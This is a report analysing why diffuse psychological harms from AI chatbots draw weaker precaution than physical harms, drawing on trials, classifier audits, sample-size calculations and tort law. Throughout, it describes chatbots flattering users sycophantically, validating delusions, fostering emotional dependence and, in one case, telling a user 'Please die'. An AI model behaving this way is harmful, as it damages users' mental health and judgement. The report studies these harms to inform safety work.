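# Why diffuse psychological harms from AI get weaker precaution than physical harms

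## The harms compared and the meaning of precaution

Diffuse psychological harm from AI is damage to mental health, relationships or judgement that chatbots cause in small amounts across many users. It usually happens over months, and usually no one can tell which users were harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT alone at 900 million. At that scale, an effect too small for any one person to notice could still add up to thousands of illnesses.

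Researchers disagree about how large AI's psychological effects are, which is a separate question from how institutions act in the meantime. Engineers, regulators and courts have long worked to prevent physical injuries, often before anyone can prove that a given product will cause them. This report examines the claim that they take less care to prevent psychological harm of similar severity when it is diffuse. Testing this claim requires fairly exact definitions, because "psychological harm" can mean anything from an insult to a psychosis, and "precaution" can mean anything from a survey to a ban.

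### Five kinds of harm

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) say a chatbot companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a lonely user may benefit from a companion on balance and still be harmed, because a better design would have spared them some loss. Under this definition, every claim that a companion harmed someone is also a claim that the companion or its design caused them to be worse off.

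Bodily injury is damage to the body, including death. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 60-year-old who changed his diet after consulting the chatbot and took sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later, he arrived in an emergency department with bromism, which is poisoning from long exposure to bromide. Although his symptoms were paranoia and hallucinations, the injury counts as bodily because a chemical caused it and doctors could identify that chemical.

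Psychiatric injury is a mental disorder that a clinician could diagnose. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a case of new-onset psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, in connection with chatbot use. Morrin and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, studied 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group, which cover more cases but are weaker evidence. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. People chose to send these accounts in, nobody verified them, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones contained delusions. The accounts justify further study but don't provide an estimate of how often this happens.

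Emotional distress is the legal term for mental suffering, whether or not it amounts to a disorder. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) recount in *Risk of What?* how Google's Gemini chatbot, asked a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents, called the user a burden on society and added "Please die." A message like that can upset someone badly without causing illness. The lower boundary of distress is also unclear. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms drawn from social media posts, separates severe crises from "ordinary user anxiety", and both from annoyance with software.

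Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a user of Replika, a companion app, who knew the companion was a program but could not see how to leave it. The user wondered what would happen to the companion if the conversations ended. Other Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion. Nothing in the post shows that the companion had displaced anyone else in the user's life, and a reader could take the attachment for harmless affection, which is how dependence often looks from outside.

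Epistemic harm is damage to a person's ability to form accurate beliefs or think independently. The most commonly cited cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) cites research in which people who interacted with sycophantic systems became more convinced they had been right and less willing to settle conflicts with others. These users may well be satisfied with the interaction, so their own reports are a poor guide to the damage.

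### What makes a harm diffuse

A harm is diffuse when it is spread thinly over many people, appears slowly, and is hard to trace to one cause in any one person. Depression after chatbot use would be a good example. Depression is common among people who never use chatbots, so each new case has an ordinary explanation. The added risk per person is small. It also appears late. Among the accounts Morrin and colleagues collected that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months.

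Other causes are nearly always present. About a third of the people in those accounts reportedly had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, and 57% of the accounts mentioned social isolation as an outcome, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot, using it may have made them lonely, or both. Users also play a part, since nobody forces an adult to spend a fourth hour on a companion app, and the adult's circumstances influence how that hour affects them.

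Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a company cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it builds up slowly and depends on the user. An affectionate reply that is harmless once may be harmful the hundredth time, or harmful to a different user. The Microsoft researchers contrast this with attempts to misuse a model, which involve an adversary, a clear criterion of success and a point at which the safeguards failed. All three are absent when a user gradually becomes depressed over a winter.

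Diffuse and psychological are different properties, though, and the argument fails if it confuses them. A suicide after chatbot use is a visible event with a date and a bereaved family, which is why Megan Garcia could sue the companion company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A slight rise in depression across a user base has no date and no plaintiff. Bodily harms can also be either concentrated or diffuse. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026) reports a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed the schedule on which their daughter reduced her anti-seizure medication before she died. Her death is a visible event, whereas a food contaminant that slightly raises cancer rates twenty years later does bodily harm that is diffuse. A firm institutional response to suicides is therefore not evidence that institutions take diffuse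 mental harm seriously, particularly as a suicide is also a bodily death. If they neglect the contaminant as well, the problem is that the harm is diffuse and has little to do with whether it is psychological.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in their test of chatbots. They look for acute failures, such as enabling self-harm, which call for hard safeguards or referral to human help, and for repeated risks that each stay below that threshold and call for gentler correction. Knox and colleagues describe the suicides as only the most visible part of a wider spectrum of potential harm. They may be right, but the suicides alone don't show how much other harm there is.

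Diffuse harm can still be the larger part of the total. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's point that many people at a small risk may produce more cases than a few people at a high one. Rose also saw that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, which may weaken public support. According to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, protecting the few at high risk appeals more because it concentrates on those who seem most likely to benefit. Lawsuits are not a reliable substitute for population-wide measures, because people who do not know that a product harmed them do not sue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), an economic analysis of accident law, lists the chance that a party will never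 be sued for the harm it does among the four considerations that determine whether to rely on liability or regulate in advance.

### The steps of precaution

Precaution means acting to prevent a harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. The best-known version of the idea is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extended the idea to human health. It says that missing proof of cause and effect, or of how the effect grows with the dose, should not be used to justify inaction. But it also calls first for as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, warns against aiming at zero risk, and accepts that doing nothing may sometimes be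 the right response.

Several steps lie between doing nothing about a chatbot and banning it, and the mildest is measuring how it behaves. Akpinar and colleagues built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot reply that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm, including replies that present the chatbot as better than human company or promise to agree with the user whatever the evidence. On replies labelled by a human, the best detector was right in 86% of the cases it flagged and caught 76% of those it should have flagged, averaged over the eight kinds. A company could use such detectors to track how often its model gives these replies over time, but it would not learn from this how many users fell ill.

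A second step is to warn users. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that the services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that notices do much against emotional attachment, since some people still believe a chatbot is human after being told explicitly that it is not. A third step is for a company to report evidence of harm to a regulator or the public. Morrin and colleagues had to work from a support group's web form because no surveillance data existed.

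Limiting is stronger still because it changes the product, for example by capping the length of conversations or removing companion features for children. The strongest step is withholding release until the product has passed a test. The Commission observed that requiring prior approval reverses the burden of proof, since the law then treats a product as dangerous until the business shows that it is safe.

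The order reflects how much each step constrains a company, and a stricter step does not necessarily prevent more harm. Timing matters at least as much as strictness. The Commission pointed out that when effects surface only years later, people can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure. Waiting for proof of a slow harm therefore means acting after most of the damage has occurred.

### Equal burdens and two products

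A fair comparison needs a common measure. Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, and adding the number of people gives an expected burden:

expected burden = number of users × added probability of harm × severity of the harm

The equal-burden test is whether two risks with the same expected burden receive equal care. It follows a precedent in the Commission's rule of non-discrimination, under which comparable situations should not be treated differently without objective grounds. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, lists that rule next to proportionality and consistency with earlier measures. Equal care can involve different measures. A faulty battery calls for a recall, while a companion chatbot may call for a limit on use. If their expected burdens are the same, an institution should go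 equally far up the steps for each, equally early, and on the same amount of evidence. Unequal treatment needs a reason, but it may be justified on objective grounds.

Two hypothetical products illustrate the test. Product A is a companion feature with 10 million users. It raises the share of users who go through a six-month depressive episode from 2.0% to 2.1%, or from 200,000 people to 210,000. The 10,000 extra episodes are what remains after subtracting the users whom the companion kept out of depression. Product B has a fault that kills 50 of its users.

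The two burdens are equal if 200 depressive episodes count as much as one death, and whether that rate is reasonable depends on how bad depression is. Suppose each of product B's 50 deaths takes away 40 years of healthy life, or 2,000 years in all. Product A's 10,000 episodes add up to the same loss if each removes 40% of the value of the half-year it lasts (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2,000). If each removes only 20%, A's burden is half of B's. The exact rate matters less than the fact that the totals are roughly equal. The number of users makes them so, which means that a harm too mild per person to reach a company's severity threshold can still be large in total.

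The harm from B is much easier to see than the harm from A. B causes 50 deaths, and an engineer can find the fault. A's feature adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of depression for each user, and it causes only one in 21 of the cases among its users. A large enough trial could show that the feature causes depression, but not which users' depression it caused.

### Why safety engineering grew up around physical damage

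Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York explain how engineers' idea of safety came to leave out a product like A. System safety, the discipline of designing whole systems so that their risks stay acceptable, spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. The machines of that time followed fixed rules within one domain and could do only limited kinds of harm. Physical damage was also easy to observe and measure, and almost nobody disputed that it was bad. Engineers considered psychology mainly as a cause of physical accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions.

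The York group wants safety engineering to include psychological harm in its definition of harm, because chatbots can hurt people through what they write, such as toxic or manipulative messages. The group argues that lawmakers had already broadened their idea of online safety in response to social media, and that researchers now have better tools for assessing psychological risk. Safety engineers had also expanded their definition before, to include environmental damage. The group deliberately defines psychological harm broadly, as any emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration. A product is unsafe only if the risk of such harm is unacceptable, so a chatbot is not unsafe merely because it annoys someone.

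Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm, which they define as damage to whole communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. These effects are indirect and long-term, and politics, culture and the economy also shape them. Nobody can identify them from a model's outputs, so they are in some sense "non-testable". Including them would also make the discipline responsible for nearly every bad outcome.

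The line makes sense for engineers but is hard to apply to diffuse harm. Product A's effect, too, is slow, depends on outside influences, and can't be found by inspecting single outputs. The York group puts epistemic harm on both sides of the line, listing "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms to assess and the loss of mental autonomy among the systemic ones. The difficulty is clearest in their worked example, a bow-tie diagram that puts an undesired event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences on the right. The event they chose is a toxic reply, which fits the Gemini message well, but Product A may never produce a reply that anyone would put in the middle.

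Ifländer and colleagues propose the term "affective safety" for the risks that exist because humans have emotions, and they find that existing frameworks cover these risks "either narrowly or not at all". Laws on companion chatbots address them in detail but apply to few products, while general AI rules apply to many products but treat emotion as a side issue. They see a similar gap in technical work, citing a review of 144 open safety datasets that found little on emotional harm. In their view, existing work mostly covers harm from a single reply but misses harm that accumulates. Part of the reason is that the human raters used in training judge one response at a time. These raters tend to reward warmth and agreement, and no one scores the effect of a thousand such responses in a row.

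This is a conceptual paper, and its most striking figure, sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, comes from the conversations of users who had already suffered bad outcomes. Its finding is also about what frameworks contain, not how much care anyone takes. Fearnley and colleagues, the York group, think that engineers can adapt their existing risk assessments, but Ifländer and colleagues think that extending existing frameworks will fail and that developers first need tests that run over many turns and measures of dependence and lost autonomy. The York approach looks sufficient for the Gemini message, but for Product A it would need an estimate of the added 0.1 percentage point, which neither a bow-tie diagram nor a count of worrying replies can supply.

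## What studies show about chatbots and mental health, and why small effects go undetected

Estimating product A's effect would require a study that follows users over time and compares them with similar people who did not have the feature. Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments roughly like this. Most found average effects on mental health close to zero over a few weeks, and some found a benefit. Experiments on sycophancy found clearer changes, mainly in how people judge their own conduct. None of these studies enrolled enough people to detect a rise in depression from 2.0% to 2.1%.

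### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

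People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Someone who went through a breakup in week two, for example, may have talked more because of it, and adjusting for starting scores wouldn't account for that.

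In the randomised comparisons, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and people assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. These differences are hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues calculated them while holding daily use constant. The assignment itself affected daily use, which was 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. People with equal use in different conditions are therefore somewhat different kinds of people, and comparing them undoes part of the randomisation. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which is the safer interpretation.

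The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this. Participants used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If harm is similarly concentrated, an average over people who chat for five minutes a day will mostly miss it.

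For a larger experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of an open model to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The versions that sought one most strongly expressed emotion, claimed lived experience and confided in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

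After a month, people who used relationship-seeking versions had the same emotional health as people who used relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. But users of the relationship-seeking versions were more attached, reporting about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, as happens in addiction. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

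If one in 23 of 10 million users showed this pattern, that would be about 430,000 people. The burden depends on how severe the effect is, which nobody knows. The pattern consists of two trends in a participant's ratings over four weeks, and someone could show it without losing friends or sleep. It could also be the beginning of something worse, which a four-week trial would not reveal.

People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones made no difference, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

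Trials with a control group that has no chatbot are smaller. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion every day or playing word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, such a trial can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, several times the size of any health effect Kirk and colleagues found.

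Observational studies of people who took up companions on their own report more negative results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with people. The order of events makes this more persuasive than a single survey. But a person who is withdrawing from friends may take up a companion and become unhappier for the same underlying reason. The measure of companionship use also changed between the two surveys. *CoMPASS* (2026) lists several studies that link companions to greater loneliness, and others in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human contact did.

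How long people use a chatbot may matter more than any particular feature. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, users' sense of closeness to the system depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation. A company that tested a companion feature for an afternoon could measure first impressions accurately but learn little about attachment.

### Trials that found benefit

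The evidence of benefit comes mostly from chatbots built for therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a worthwhile improvement in depression scores of 0.40 standard deviations. Eight trials showed no improvement in anxiety. A second review, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found a similar improvement in depression, 0.43 standard deviations, among adolescents and young adults.

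These averages largely reflect older technology, such as scripted therapy programs, which have little in common with companion apps beyond the chat window. In the review of young people, the reliable effects came from chatbots that follow fixed rules or pick from existing replies. For generative chatbots, which compose their own text as ChatGPT does, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* also concludes that robust evidence for language models is lacking because the trials are small.

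*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions in which students who used an AI program had more positive moods than the control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the program. The MIT trial found a similar fall in loneliness but had nothing to compare it with, and the control group's improvement in the 2026 trial suggests that the fall might have happened anyway.

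A treatment can improve the average depression score while making a few people worse, and trials with a hundred people per group are as poor at detecting rare harms as rare benefits. The benefits still matter for product A, because its 10,000 extra episodes are the number it causes minus the number it prevents. A study that counted only the users who became ill would overstate the damage.

### Sycophancy and judgement

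The effects are larger when researchers measure judgement immediately after a conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined quarrels.

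Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference, which suggests that warning labels may do little. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions minutes after one conversation and did not track who later apologised.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs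 to be replicated. Because the published comparison is with a neutral chatbot, it is evidence about the effect of making a chatbot sycophantic, and doesn't show whether chatbot users were worse off than people who used none.

The same team tested whether one conversation about a conflict makes people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. It did neither among 1,099 participants. This seems at odds with the results on quarrels, which Cheng and Lee also worked on, but people can feel more in the right without blaming the other side more.

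Economists have found something close to the opposite for other kinds of decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made them slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the moderating effect disappeared, but people's choices became no more extreme than those of people without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% expected a polarising effect.

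The main dispute is over what to compare chatbot use with. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the earlier work by Cheng's group compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one, so it can't show whether people judge worse with a chatbot than alone. Their own experiment can show this, but only for decisions where a chatbot has useful facts to add, and these facts seem to have outweighed the flattery. When someone asks about a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's side of the story and few facts to add. Both results may be right, in which case the harm would depend on what people use chatbots for.

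Rising confidence alone does not prove harm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants grew more confident after discussing everyday questions with an AI, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase did not differ significantly between objective and sycophantic versions. Confidence becomes a problem when accuracy does not rise with it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule from examples. A sycophantic AI supplied examples that fitted what users already believed, so they discovered the rule less often and felt more certain. This is a small epistemic harm, though the experiment lasted only one session and concerned a puzzle.

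Two of these teams also tested which chatbots people prefer. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an exaggeratedly sycophantic model less than the ordinary one, so people may like about as much flattery as current products offer.

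### What OpenAI's weekly figures mean

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these estimates in October 2025, so the percentages amount to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same attachment figure. By February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, which would raise each number by an eighth if the rates stayed constant. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

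The figures are uncertain because the conditions are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is having a psychotic episode, and a classifier wrongly flags only one healthy user in 1,000. Among 10,000 users, it will flag about ten healthy people and at most one who is ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Clinicians who rated the model's replies in such conversations agreed only 71–77% of the time.

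Better classifiers would still not show whether ChatGPT caused the conditions they detect. A prevalence figure includes users who would have had the condition anyway and users who came to the chatbot because they were already ill. It leaves out people the chatbot kept well. Estimating ChatGPT's effect requires the rate among similar people who don't use it, which OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for psychosis and mania doesn't provide. If the rate among non-users were also 0.07%, ChatGPT would appear to have no net effect. A rate of 0.05% would suggest that it adds cases, and a rate of 0.10% would suggest that it prevents them.

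In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, cites a somewhat dated estimate that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. People seek treatment because they are at risk, so nobody concludes that treatment causes half of all suicides. Similarly, so many people use chatbots for support that some will die by suicide whatever the chatbots do. The important question is whether chatbots make suicide more or less likely.

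OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and left out ordinary depression because its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. Those priorities are sensible for a crisis team, but they mean that a feature like product A could cause thousands of six-month depressive episodes without changing any of the three figures much. OpenAI also reported that an update cut undesirable replies by 65–80% across these areas, but this measures replies against the company's own guidelines, not how users fared.

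### Case reports, simulated users and classifiers

Without large trials, researchers have turned to evidence that is quicker to collect, such as case reports, which can show that something happens and suggest how. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that two of its authors have seen patients in British clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to involve a chatbot, much as in press accounts. It adds that cause is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports. Case reports are most informative when the illness is otherwise very rare, as bromism is today. They are nearly useless for product A because its extra cases look like any other depression.

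Simulation lets researchers test dangerous conversations without endangering anyone. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of a small OpenAI model play a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. Over 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This supports their idea of a feedback loop, but only for the chatbot's half, because the user was also a language model. They accept that its imitation of a paranoid person reveals little about human thinking.

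In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) took 18 real cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide and varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. They ran these on four models for 157,054 turns. Another model rated 37% of the graded replies as likely to make matters worse and 53% as likely to improve them. Developers can use such a test before release to find out which situations their model handles badly.

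The 37% does not measure how often harm occurs, because the scenarios come from some of the worst known cases and the simulated user's messages follow a clinical script in which symptoms progress in stages. The grading model also graded each reply without the preceding conversation, which made the grades independent of one another but removed the build-up that makes a long conversation different from a short one.

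*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to simulate a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can become confident of something false if the chatbot selects what it reports in order to please them. Telling the simulated user that the chatbot may be sycophantic made this outcome much rarer but did not eliminate it. The result is evidence against the view that only irrational people are at risk, but it doesn't measure how many people are affected.

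One advantage of classifiers is that they can be used on real conversations. Insel describes an audit by Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash. An AI judge marked 800 of 20,000 conversations as high-risk for suicide or self-harm, and Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found that 80 were high-risk and the rest were false alarms. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of the 80. The audit is reassuring about Ash's replies, but it could not show how many high-risk conversations both systems missed, or what happened to users afterwards.

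Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft built detectors that are more limited by design. They check only the chatbot's replies, one at a time, for behaviours such as claiming emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. A company can therefore use them without analysing what users write, and it can change the behaviours they measure. The detectors flagged 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of chatbot conversations and 14.9% in a set with delusional themes. Flags also clustered. A reply that encouraged attachment was about seven times as likely as usual right after another one.

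The method provides no information about the user, including whether the chatbot helped them. Akpinar and colleagues say that someone still has to establish which patterns of replies predict bad outcomes. The closest test so far is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which used a relationship-seeking model that showed several of the same behaviours. Over four weeks, the model increased users' attachment but had no measurable effect on their emotional health.

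The method may also miss harm from unremarkable replies, since the researchers chose behaviours that are recognisable in a single response. Flattering advice like that tested by Cheng and colleagues need not contain the promise of unconditional agreement that one of the detectors flags. In the MIT trial, heavy users who discussed non-personal topics showed more dependence, but conversations about history or technology would rarely trigger a detector for emotional language. A company judged only by its flags could train its model to stop claiming feelings and leave it just as agreeable.

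### The sample size for product A

To test product A in a randomised trial, the company would give the feature to one group, withhold it from another, and count depressive episodes in both. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the feature (0.020) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.021). Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The required sample size is then 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0206) ÷ 0.000001, or about 315,000 people per group.

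The number is so large because the formula for it divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people required. With 315,000 people in each group, one would expect 6,300 episodes without the feature and 6,615 with it. Chance typically shifts the gap between two such groups by about 110 episodes, so a gap of 315 stands out. With 300 people in each group, the expected counts are 6.0 and 6.3, a gap of 0.3, while chance typically shifts the gap by three or four. A trial this small would find a significant difference about 5% of the time, about as often as if the feature were harmless.

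The same formula gives the smallest increase that a trial of a given size can reliably detect. The last column of the table shows how many extra episodes that increase would mean among product A's 10 million users.

| People per group | Smallest detectable rise from 2.0% | Extra episodes among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | to about 6.6% | 460,000 |
| 1,000 | to about 4.2% | 220,000 |
| 10,000 | to about 2.6% | 60,000 |
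| 315,000 | to 2.1% | 10,000 |

A test with a few hundred people before release would therefore probably miss a feature that doubled the rate of depression. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot trial with the right structure. It compares a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a group that only filled in assessments. But it has only 185 adults across the three groups, so if 2% became depressed during the study, that would be about one person per group.

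Counting episodes ignores everyone who becomes somewhat sadder without becoming ill. Suppose that depression scores follow a bell curve, that the worst 2% count as ill, and that the feature shifts everyone slightly towards the bad end. A shift of only 0.02 standard deviations would raise the rate of illness from 2.0% to 2.1%. A trial that compared average scores would need about 39,000 people per group to detect that shift, or fewer if it adjusted for starting scores. This is considerably fewer than a trial that counted episodes would need, but it assumes that everyone shifts. If the feature badly harms one user in 1,000 and doesn't affect the rest, the average will barely change.

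By the same reasoning, a null result can rule out very little. Kirk and colleagues reported a confidence interval for emotional health of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is precise by the standards of psychology. On the bell-curve assumption, a harmful shift of 0.05 standard deviations would raise the rate of depression from 2.0% to about 2.25%. Among 10 million users, that would be about 25,000 extra episodes, two and a half times product A's effect. The trial gives good reason to doubt a large average harm within a month, but it does not rule out a harm bigger than product A's.

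A company with millions of users does not have this limit. Two groups of 315,000 together make up about 6% of product A's users. Companies can compare groups of users while introducing a feature gradually. With 5 million people in each group, the gap between 2.0% and 2.1% would be about 11 times what chance normally produces.

Besides enrolling enough people, the company would have to find out who became depressed. If it used a classifier that detected half of the depressed users from their messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the measured difference would shrink by about half. The company would then need about 1.3 million people per group, which it could still manage. Dropout would be harder to handle. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 11% of participants did not finish. If the same share left product A's trial, and the rate of depression among those who left differed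 by one percentage point between the groups, the error would be as large as the effect.

A classifier could also give misleading results however many users the company studied. A companion feature that invites people to confide will lead them to send more sad messages even if nobody becomes sadder, so the group with the feature would look worse off. The company would have to ask both groups the same questions about their mood outside the chat, and keep asking for long enough to see a six-month illness begin.

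## How tort law limits claims for mental harm

A company that could run such a study would still need a reason to pay for it, such as the risk of lawsuits. Tort law, under which people claim compensation for wrongful injury, creates that risk mainly for bodily harm. American courts in particular reject many claims for mental harm without considering how ill the plaintiff is.

An invented case helps compare the rules. A man talks to a chatbot every evening for eight months. It agrees with his theories, and he comes to believe that newsreaders are sending him coded warnings. He spends six weeks in hospital with psychosis and loses his job, but he never hurts himself and is never in physical danger. Assume he can prove that the company was careless and that the chatbot made him ill, although both would be difficult.

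### Why a bodily injury makes the difference

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove five things: (1) the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, (2) the defendant breached it by acting unreasonably, (3) the breach in fact caused the harm, (4) the link between the breach and the harm was close enough for the law to recognise (proximate cause), and (5) the harm is of a kind the law compensates. The man in the example has a serious illness, so one might expect the dispute to be about the first four.

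Courts usually handle claims for mental harm by asking whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Open Casebook's *Duty* explains that this is a yes-or-no question of law, which a judge can decide early in the case. If the judge finds no duty, the jury never hears about the plaintiff's psychosis, and the plaintiff may never see the company's internal documents.

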